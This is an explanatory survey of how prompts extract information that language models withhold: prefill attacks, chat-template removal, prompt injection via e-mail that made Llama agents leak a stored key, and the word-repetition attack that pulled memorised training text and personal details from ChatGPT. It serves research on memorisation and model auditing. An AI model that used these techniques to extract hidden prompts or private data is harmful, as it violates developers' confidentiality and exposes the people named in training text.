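# Prompt-based extraction of information that language models withhold, and the limits of prompt-based confidentiality

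## What it means for a language model to withhold information

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to continue a question with an answer. These models hold a lot of information that does not appear in their ordinary replies, including passages from the text they learned from, facts that a developer has trained them to avoid, and instructions that a company has hidden from its customers. This is called *withheld information*. *Elicitation* is finding inputs that bring it out, and it is called *extraction* when somebody wants the information kept from the person asking. The input is usually a *prompt*, the text that a person sends to the model, so people can often extract information just by typing.

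"Withheld" describes the output and implies no motive. Often nobody wanted to hide the fact, and the question didn't elicit it.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred repetitions.

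The probabilities depend on the *weights*, the numbers set during training that store what the model learned, and on the *context*, all the text the model can read while it answers. The context includes the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and usually a *system prompt*, which contains instructions that the developer places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Only the context changes from one user or conversation to the next.

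How the software picks each token affects whether a prompt gives the same answer every time. If it always takes the most likely token (*greedy* decoding), the answer doesn't change. Many products instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens, so the answer can differ on each try. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small drop in each one makes a long passage much less likely. A fifty-token passage comes out in full about 60% of the time if each token has a probability of 99%, but only about once in two hundred tries if each has 90%.

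*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that greedy decoding fails to recover but random sampling sometimes does. The researchers gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, the first fifty tokens of a passage from its training text and checked whether it produced the next fifty. Greedy decoding got the first thirty-six right. The correct thirty-seventh token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling at random from the forty most likely tokens at each step reproduces all fifty with probability 16.2%.

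### Where the information sits and why it stays there

Nobody can find and delete a single line in a model's weights that holds a given fact. A system prompt, by contrast, is plain text, and so is material that enters the context later, such as a retrieved document, a stored note about the user or an e-mail that the model has opened. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer, and the company running the model may show users only a summary of it or nothing at all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists access to this raw reasoning as a separate item among the kinds of access a company can grant an outside tester.

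The simplest reason a model leaves information out of an answer is that the question does not evoke it. For example, a model may fail to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, although it can say where Oasis first played. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the missing name. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four further questions about it, two forward (from band to club, in this example) and two backward. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. This test of knowing is strict, since trouble with one of the four questions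 is enough to fail it, and Wikipedia is about the most favorable source one could choose. Still, the backward questions were no harder than the forward ones when they were made multiple choice, which suggests that the models had stored the link but the open question did not evoke it.

Training can also suppress an answer that a model would otherwise give. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually answers questions about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang falsely, but occasionally answers truthfully. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, take the true answers as a sign that the model has the facts and that training suppressed them. Their better evidence comes from training the models further on general examples of honest answering. The smaller of their two models then stated 73%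 of a list of reference facts over ten tries per question, up from 26%. The new examples did not touch the censored topics, so the weights must already have held those facts.

A model may also withhold information because an instruction forbids it to answer. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) uses a nearly minimal example, a system prompt that contains the key 1337 and an order never to show it. Models follow such orders because developers train them to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But the system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one stream of text with markers between the parts, and only training makes the model give one part priority over another.

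Evertz and colleagues tested how well such an order protects a secret. They connected two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to Google Mail and Google Drive, then used a hostile e-mail to request a secret key stored in a file. Each model sent the key in 99% of trials. Adding a prohibition to the system prompt reduced this to 34% for the smaller model and 21% for the larger, but when the researchers rewrote the e-mail to get around the prohibition, the rates rose to 97% and 94%. The test is small (100 trials per setting) and the models date from 2024, but it shows why a low leak rate offers little reassurance when the attack has not been revised to get around the defense.

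The location of withheld information and the reason a model withholds it vary independently. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to obey an encoded instruction in its context and to deny what the instruction said. The secret was in the model's context, and the model withheld it because of its training.

### What the asker can reach

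A person with *black-box access* to a model can only send it text and read its replies, like any user of a chat website. Some services also accept a *prefill*, where the user writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Models normally refuse in the opening words of a reply. If a prefill replaces those words with the start of a compliant sentence, the secret may be the most likely continuation. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hold known secrets and deny them, then tried a range of methods for extracting the secrets. Methods based on prefill worked best overall.

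One can also sample a chat model without its *chat template*, the set of markers that divides a conversation into system, user and assistant turns. Developers probably do most of their refusal training on the assistant's turn inside that format. Without the markers, the model goes back to continuing a document. Casademunt and colleagues found this to be among the most reliable ways to get true statements about censored topics, and it didn't require access to the model's internals.

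Anyone who downloads an open model holds the weights and can read internal states, disturb them or retrain the model. A company can also grant access between this and text alone, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access. For example, testers may see the probabilities of output tokens or train the model on their own data, while the weights stay on the company's servers. With token probabilities, a tester can find that a passage has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, without the million tries it might take to see it in the model's output.

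Evaluators elicit withheld information with the same techniques that attackers use to extract it. Researchers who audit models for hidden knowledge take their methods, and the names for them, from the literature on breaking models, so a careful audit may consist of "prefill attacks" and "many-shot jailbreaking" (filling the prompt with examples of compliance until the model continues the pattern). Evaluators and attackers differ in whether they have permission, what they do with the results, and what resources they have. A company may give an evaluator a version of the model without refusal training, or switch off the filters around it, and attackers get neither. But evaluators may have less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least twenty working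 days for most evaluations. Attackers have as long as the model stays in service, so an evaluator finding nothing in a week is weak evidence about what attackers will find in a year.

### What counts as getting it out

The strictest standard is *verbatim recovery*, where the output reproduces the secret token for token. It is popular in research on training text partly because a program can check it. However, a model can produce short matches without having memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and tested whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training text and about 1.8% of comparable passages from after the training cutoff, which it cannot have memorised. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recovery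 could be expected from predictable prose alone. With fifty tokens, the problem almost disappeared.

*Paraphrase* gives the content in other words, so a judge must decide whether the content is the same. Cywiński and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how close each guess at a hidden instruction came to the real one. Hayes and colleagues define a standard between exact copying and paraphrase, in which an output counts if it lies within a set distance of the original, so a changed comma does not make it a failure.

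An asker may also get only *a guess better than chance*, which is called inferential leakage. Another model that Cywiński and colleagues trained gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. Its answers never state the gender, but a reader who can guess it correctly well over half the time has learned something. How much this matters depends on the secret. A slight edge in guessing a long password is nearly useless, but for a yes-or-no fact about someone's health it could be most of what there is to learn.

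Last, the asker may want *a copy that works as well as the original*. Someone trying to get a company's system prompt may not care about its wording. A reconstructed prompt is good enough for them if it makes another chatbot behave the same way, even if the two texts share few sentences. Running both prompts and comparing the behaviour tests for this. A filter that blocks the exact text of the prompt would stop verbatim recovery but might do nothing to prevent a working reconstruction.

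### One answer in a thousand

Where answers are random draws, a single refusal settles very little. Suppose that a given prompt brings out the secret with probability p on each try. The probability of failure on one try is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability of failure on all of n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the secret appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model reveals a secret in one answer in a thousand (p = 0.001), the chance of seeing it is about 1% in ten tries, 9.5% in a hundred, and 63% in a thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 tries. A developer who checks by hand a few dozen times will most likely see nothing and may conclude that the secret is safe, but a short script can easily make 3,000 tries. Hayes and colleagues tested the formula on 250 passages with a smaller Pythia model, generating 1,000 continuations for each,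 and the observed frequencies matched the predicted ones.

The formula applies only when each try starts a new conversation with the same prompt. Under greedy decoding, p is either 0 or 1, so repetition adds nothing. A service can also keep n low by limiting how many queries one person sends. The asker also has to recognise the secret when it appears among hundreds of wrong answers. This is easy with a credit card number, which a thief can try out elsewhere. Where no outside check exists, the asker has to compare the answers with each other. Casademunt and colleagues did this by pooling ten answers and counting a fact as extracted only if more of them stated it than contradicted it.

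Cooper and colleagues give an example of a passage for which p is 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand queries per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. For some books, a passage with that probability can still count as memorised, because comparable text from outside the training data is even less probable. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models store but do not express, found less extreme cases. For some questions, a model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

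Repeated failures put an upper limit on p, but only for the prompt, level of access and token-sampling method that were tested. A different wording or a prefill has its own p, which could be thousands of times larger. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as a fact about the procedure that produced it, and Charnock and colleagues add that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the enormous space of possible inputs. Since nobody can try every prompt, one person's failure to extract information does not by itself show that it can't be extracted.

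## 2019–2022: How the wording of a prompt changes what a model shows

Researchers first learned that failing a question is weak evidence that a model lacks the answer by testing models on ordinary facts that nobody wanted to hide. Much of this work grew out of LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts a model picks up just from learning to predict words.

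### Fill-in-the-blank tests

LAMA treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, *born in* and Florence. The researchers wrote one sentence for each relation and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". Their best results came from BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. BERT gave a probability to each of about 21,000 words, and the researchers counted a fact as known if the right word had the highest probability.

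The largest part of the test has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations. The smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of them right and the larger one 32.3%, only a modest improvement over the 22.0% that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score. But the right word was among BERT's top ten answers about 60% of the time. For example, the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. When asked for his birthplace, the larger BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, but Rome ranked first, so the test counted the fact as unknown.

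Petroni and colleagues noticed that models scored higher on some relations when the prompt was worded differently, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the factual knowledge the models contained. They compared this to a database that stores employment under "works-for". A user who searches for "is-working-for" finds nothing, although the database has the information.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound on what a model can be shown to know by collecting alternative prompts. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and kept the words connecting them. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They picked the best prompts using a separate set of facts, then scored them on LAMA. BERT's weights stayed the same throughout.

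| How the researchers asked | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten prompt per relation | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Fact counts if any one prompt gets it right | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Some very small changes in wording helped. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, which is correct.

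An ordinary user could not reach the score in the last row of the table, because picking the right prompt for each fact requires knowing the answer. Someone who can check guesses elsewhere could get closer to it. The other rows also call for some caution, since the answers in LAMA are very uneven (for native language, more than half are French). When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the combination of prompts raised the smaller BERT's score from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the ordinary scoring. Some of the improvement probably came from prompts that made common answers more likely.

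### When the prompt supplies the answer

A lower bound is valid only if the right answers come from the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that they can also come from the prompt. Their method, OptiPrompt, surrounds the subject's name with lists of numbers instead of ordinary words. These lists have the same form as the model's internal representations of words, and OptiPrompt adjusts them step by step until the right answers for several hundred training facts become more probable. This requires access to the model's weights but doesn't change them. OptiPrompt raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA to 48.6%.

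The researchers then ran the same method on an untrained network built like BERT but with random weights. It still got some of the facts right, because the prompt had encoded patterns from the training facts, such as the most common answer for a relation. A simple statistical program trained on the same facts, without a language model, scored 24.6%. An earlier automatic method had produced a near-gibberish prompt for the relation "position held" that made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

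To find out how much of the improvement was real, Zhong and colleagues set aside every fact that they could predict from the training facts alone. On the remaining 23,493 facts, the handwritten prompts scored 24.3%, the prompts of Jiang and colleagues 25.6%, and OptiPrompt 33.0%. OptiPrompt therefore led the handwritten prompts by 8.7 points on these harder facts, compared with 17.5 points on the full test. The researchers warn that some of the harder facts may be guessable too. Better prompts still seem to bring out more of what BERT learned, but the gain is smaller than the full-test scores suggest.

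*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found more evidence that BERT-like models were often guessing. It compared LAMA with a new set of facts in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. The five most common answers cover 48% of the facts in LAMA and under 8% in the new set. If the models were recalling facts about each subject, their answers should have spread out in the same way. But they still gave their five most frequent answers for more than half of the facts in the new set.

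A change in wording can also make a model stop giving a correct answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), irrelevant statements and negations made BERT's accuracy drop steeply. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), still considered it unclear how much of the gain from optimized prompts came from knowledge that the prompts themselves had added.

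### GPT-3 and the text around a question

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The original version had no training as an assistant. It continued whatever text it received, so a user who wanted an answer had to write the beginning of a document in which that answer would come next.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected advice on prompting GPT-3 in the essay *GPT 3*. He suggests imagining that a person has already written the text you want, and asking how its first few sentences would go. To get a simple summary, a user could write that a second grader asked what a passage means, then let GPT-3 supply the explanation. Other users wrote prompts as interviews, including one with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. When Branwen asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 often produced short reviews of famous novels instead. He fixed this by writing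 the first two or three sentences of the parody himself. A longer opening helps because it fits fewer kinds of text.

Another way to make the task clear is *few-shot prompting*, putting worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) found that a few examples greatly improved factual recall without any change to the weights. But in a French-to-English translation test that Branwen cites, a prompt with ten examples did worse than one with only the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue.

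The best-known case of framing from this period began when the programmer Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 seemed unable to tell sense from nonsense, because it gave serious answers to absurd questions, for example that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsensical ones. With this introduction and two examples of nonsense questions, GPT-3 answered normal questions and replied "yo be real" to nonsense.

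Arram Sabeti tested the idea on more questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 correctly sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. It could not have answered five of the seven sensible questions it got wrong, such as one asking for the password to Larry Page's e-mail. The model followed the examples in the prompt closely. Early on, it called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, and Sabeti realized that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense questions. After he added two sensible "How" questions, GPT-3 answered correctly.

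The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, which is easier than separating meaningful questions from nonsense. Davis (2022) let it choose between answering, saying that it didn't know, and calling the question nonsense. It dismissed a few odd but meaningful questions as nonsense, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and noted that his sample was very small. The introduction had brought out an ability that Lacker's questions had not shown, though a weaker one than the first examples suggested.

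### Presence and absence of knowledge

In July 2020 Gwern (2020) summed up this experience: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He argues that one correct answer is enough to show that a model had what it needed to produce it. A failure has many possible causes besides missing knowledge. The prompt may be unclear or have too few examples, the random choice of tokens may have been unlucky, or the way the software splits words into tokens may hide the letters that the task depends on. Showing that a model lacks some knowledge would mean ruling out these causes for every possible prompt.

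Branwen compares testing a language model to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to do well by accident, but can easily do badly if they are angry or barely speak the language. He also mentions surveys in which people report having had a fatal heart attack, which nobody takes as evidence that the respondents can't think. He therefore asks critics of language models to try several prompts and settings, and to look at where the answers go wrong, before claiming that a model can't do something.

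Some evidence supported his view. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the model. Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, and it solved half of them. GPT-3 had also scored below chance in OpenAI's paper on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to *GPT 3*, better prompts raised its score above 70%.

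However, the claim that success proves knowledge is too strong. Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, and it correctly said yes. It also said yes when he then asked about April 7. The first answer alone would have looked like knowledge of astronomy. The experiment with random weights also shows that a tuned prompt can produce right answers from a model that has no knowledge.

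Trying many prompts makes lucky guesses more common. Suppose a prompt only makes the model guess on ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If someone tries 1,000 such prompts, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts using one set of facts and scored them on another, so that they could detect a winning prompt that worked only on the first set.

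Examples in a prompt can also teach a model a skill it didn't have before. Success may then show only that the model could learn the task from the examples.

These objections matter much less for the secrets people usually want to extract. If a model outputs a random twenty-character password that appears nowhere in the prompt, guessing is not a serious explanation, so one correct output settles the question. A yes-or-no fact about a person requires many trials and a comparison with the success rate of guessing.

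The other half of the argument has a different weakness, since no test could count against the claim that a model knows something if every failure can be blamed on the prompt. In practice, Branwen did not blame every failure on the prompt. He tried to get GPT-3 to work out parity (whether a string contains an even or an odd number of ones) and looked at the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added, and he took this as a sign that the model was learning nothing from them. This is better evidence than a run of wrong answers, because partial knowledge would probably have shifted the probabilities a little. It still isn't proof, because it covers only that style of prompt, and the model may need room to write down its progress to work out parity.

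### Writing out the steps

A language model produces each token through a fixed series of calculations, called a forward pass, no matter how hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was part of the reason language models were so bad at arithmetic, and gave them a *scratchpad*, space to write intermediate steps before the answer.

Their example is 29 + 57. The model works from right to left, as children do at school:

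1. It copies both numbers and writes a carry of 0.
2. It adds the last digits, 9 + 7 = 16, then writes 6 and a carry of 1.
3. It adds the first digits and the carry, 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and writes 8 in front of the 6, with a carry of 0.
4. No digits are left and the carry is 0, so it gives the answer 86.

Each step needs only a small sum, because the earlier results are in the context and the model can read them. Without a scratchpad, the first digit the model writes is the 8, which already depends on the carry from 9 + 7. Answering directly is much harder with longer sums. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so the model must work out all the carries before it writes anything.

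Nye and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models that answered directly failed completely on these longer sums. Among the models that used scratchpads, larger ones did better.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* uses the same idea with ordinary language and no extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. With these examples, Google's model PaLM got the best result reported until then on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on the task and a separate verifier to check its solutions.

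Even the examples turned out to be optional. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The model was text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

| Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
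|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples in the prompt (Nye and colleagues) | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after further training (Nye and colleagues) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Short Python programs, examples in the prompt (Nye and colleagues) | 11% | 26.5% |
| Short Python programs, after further training (Nye and colleagues) | 20% | 41.5% |
| MultiArith, no examples (Kojima) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K, no examples (Kojima) | 10.4% | 40.7% |

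The 26.5% for Python programs depends on a generous scoring rule. The task was to predict what a program outputs, and the model often calculated the right value but wrote it next to the wrong variable name. The score would have been close to zero under the original rule. Both the prompt and the grading can therefore make a model appear to lack an ability.

Written steps don't always help, either. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on 374 programming problems written by people, it predicted the output correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one. The scratchpad improved results only with more training data.

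### More computation or a different kind of text

A prompt like Kojima's has two effects. It makes the model write more tokens before it answers, which gives it more forward passes and a place to keep intermediate results. It also changes the kind of text the model is continuing. A bare question and answer could come from a quiz, a joke or a careless forum post, while a solution in numbered steps more likely comes from a textbook.

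The earlier experiments more or less separate these effects. BERT fills in its blank in a single pass and writes no steps, so extra computation can't explain why "plays at" does better than "plays in". In the addition experiment, the researchers trained both groups of models on sums. That training established what kind of text to produce, so most of the difference between the groups must come from the written steps.

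Kojima's result mixes the two. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) compared several phrases on MultiArith with the same model. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, against 78.7% for Kojima's full sentence and 82.0% for a longer one that a program found by trying alternatives. All three invite the model to reason, so the wording matters. But the better phrases may work by getting the model to write more steps or more careful ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

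When a model has stored a withheld name or password, it doesn't need to calculate it, so changing how the prompt frames the request is the natural thing to try first, even on models that developers have trained to deny what they know. Having the model write out its steps should help more when it has to combine several clues, and those steps can also reveal a secret that the final answer leaves out.

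### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to write out reasoning steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Users of such models often don't need to ask for reasoning, and can choose how much they want with an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures showing that raising this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open model, lifted its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

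So more written reasoning still helps, at least on hard problems. This comparison doesn't measure how much a sentence like Kojima's would add, because the model reasons at both settings. Such a sentence would probably add much less than it did in 2022, when models often wrote out no reasoning without it.

Wording still affects models trained to reason. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 12–13% in three small models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing. Without examples in the prompt, the small models failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words.

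## 2021–2026: Training text recovered word for word

If a model writes out a page of a novel that was not in the prompt, the text almost certainly came from its weights, because the model has almost no chance of guessing a page word for word. Researchers call this *memorisation*, meaning that training stored a text so exactly that some prompt can make the model reproduce it.

Training rewards memorisation because a model learns by raising the probability it gives to each next token in its training text, and memorising every passage would give it a perfect score. A prompt can recover a memorised passage by repeating the words that came before it. Each correct token the model then writes makes the context more like the original, so the next token is more likely to be correct too.

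Many researchers still expected large models to memorise very little. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, had an error only about 10% lower on those pages than on pages outside its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued that the model could still have memorised a small number of passages despite this small average difference, and they searched for them.

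### Searching GPT-2's output

The researchers could send text to GPT-2 and see the probabilities it assigned to tokens, but they had no copy of its training data. They used the model to generate a lot of text, ranked the samples by signs of memorisation and checked the highest-ranked ones.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens from GPT-2 with each of three methods. The first started from an empty prompt and repeatedly produced the same popular text, including several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. The second used a high temperature for the first twenty tokens to get more varied openings, then lowered it so that random token choices would not interrupt a memorised passage. The third used five to ten tokens from web pages as the prompt.

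The simplest ranking used *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 90% it is about 1.1. Memorised text has a low perplexity, but so does "I love you" repeated fifty times. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with other measures of how predictable each sample was. One was the sample's compressed size under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Zlib can shrink a repeated phrase to a small fraction of its length, but it shrinks a random string of characters much less. If a text has a low perplexity but compresses poorly, GPT-2 was probably trained on it.

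The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and picked 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. They searched for all 1,800 on the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. This confirmed 604 different memorised passages. The best combination was web prompts ranked with zlib, where 67 of the 100 candidates were memorised. When samples from an empty prompt were ranked by perplexity alone, only 9 of the 100 were memorised.

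Much of what they found was harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 passages named people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. To separate these cases, Carlini and colleagues call a text *k-eidetic memorised* if a prompt can extract it and it appears in at most k training documents. A phone number that appears on one page qualifies at k = 1, which is much more worrying than a licence that appears on thousands of pages and qualifies only when k is in the thousands. A model that is told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, even if it has not seen the sentence before, and the definition would count this as memorisation. The researchers avoided this by using only short prompts.

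### How much the checking missed

The 604 passages made up about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Other researchers had tested models for *discoverable memorisation* by giving them the real beginning of a training passage and checking whether they completed it. These tests suggested that many models had memorised roughly 1% of their data. The gap may mean that prompts written without the training data hardly worked, or that they worked well but nobody could tell because searching the web by hand is slow.

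Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested the old attack on nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and used a program to search the training data for matching runs of at least fifty tokens. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the datasets were collected shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with them, and the researchers doubled that length to be safe. The program found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model, which showed that the old attack had worked far better than its inventors could confirm.

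Even after several hundred billion tokens of output from one of these models, GPT-Neo 6B, the attack had recovered only about 35% of the passages that an earlier test had shown the model could complete when given the beginning. The attack also recovered 618 passages from the same data that the completion test had marked as not memorised. The test probably missed them because it relied on a single greedy answer. A passage that fails either test can therefore still be in the weights.

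### A chat model that looked safe

Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI has not published its training data, so they searched for matches in nine terabytes of web text combined from four public datasets. They first gave the model random snippets and asked it to continue them. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, only 0.02% belonged to a copied sequence of at least fifty tokens, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Chat training seemed to have almost eliminated this copying.

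This changed when the researchers asked the chat model to repeat a single word without stopping. It repeated the word a few hundred times and then began producing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from web pages in the training data. The model produced training text about 150 times as often as under ordinary requests. The researchers spent $200 and extracted over 10,000 different passages, the longest of them more than 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained real personal details that the model had memorised.

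The attack only worked with single-token words. In the instruct version, where the researchers could see probabilities, the chance of repeating such a word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that repeating a token affects a model much like the marker that separates documents in its training data. Developers join many documents end to end, so a model learns to ignore everything before that marker and start a new text. If repetition triggers the same reset, the model stops treating the conversation as a conversation. They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, whose internal state at each repeated token grew closer to its state at the start of a document. But LLaMA 7B didn't output training text when it stopped repeating the token,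 so the explanation for ChatGPT is still a guess.

### Why chat training hid the text

Chat training changes how a model responds to the beginning of a passage. A base model, which has had no chat training, continues the passage. A chat model receives the same words inside a user's turn, so it is likely to begin an answer instead. For example, when the researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of a memorised text about the BBC and asked it to continue, it apologised and said that they had not supplied the number of staff. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests for training data. A model may still have the passage memorised after both kinds of training.

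To test this, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, removed the last fifty tokens from each, and asked the model to complete them.

| Model | Exact completions |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 3.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% |

The chat model had written all 1,000 passages itself a little earlier, so the 3.5% does not mean that it had forgotten the rest. The instruct model had memorised most of them too. OpenAI had probably given the two models different later training, so the passages must have come from the long first stage of training that both models share. Chat training is far shorter, and other studies have found that models forget memorised text slowly. After chat training, the model was unlikely to give these passages in reply to a question, but it was still likely to produce them when continuing the right document.

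Earlier tests missed this because their results depended both on whether the model had stored a passage and on whether it would continue one when asked in an ordinary way. The second factor hardly matters for a base model, but it can account for almost the whole result for a chat model. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend testing the base model, before chat training, but outsiders could not do this because OpenAI had not released it.

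The researchers' figures are probably too low. They searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found that 150 were memorised, but their nine-terabyte collection of text contained only 70 of those. The repetition attack worked on ChatGPT but failed on the other commercial models they tried. They reported it to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Blocking the prompt would not have removed the memorised passages from the model's weights.

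### Extractable within how many tries?

A test that asks once and takes the most likely answer gives a yes or a no. Hayes and colleagues replaced this with *(n, p)-discoverable extraction*. Someone gives the model the beginning of a passage n times, drawing a random continuation each time. The passage counts as extractable if the chance of getting the exact rest at least once is p or more. Here p is the overall chance that the tester has chosen as the threshold. If q is the chance of success on a single try, the repeated-sampling formula gives the condition

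1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Take the passage that Pythia 12B reproduces with probability 16.2% on each try, although greedy decoding never produces it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the number of tries must be at least

log(0.05) / log(0.838) ≈ 16.95

The passage is extractable at p = 0.95 with 17 tries but not with 16. Under the older test, it would have counted as not memorised.

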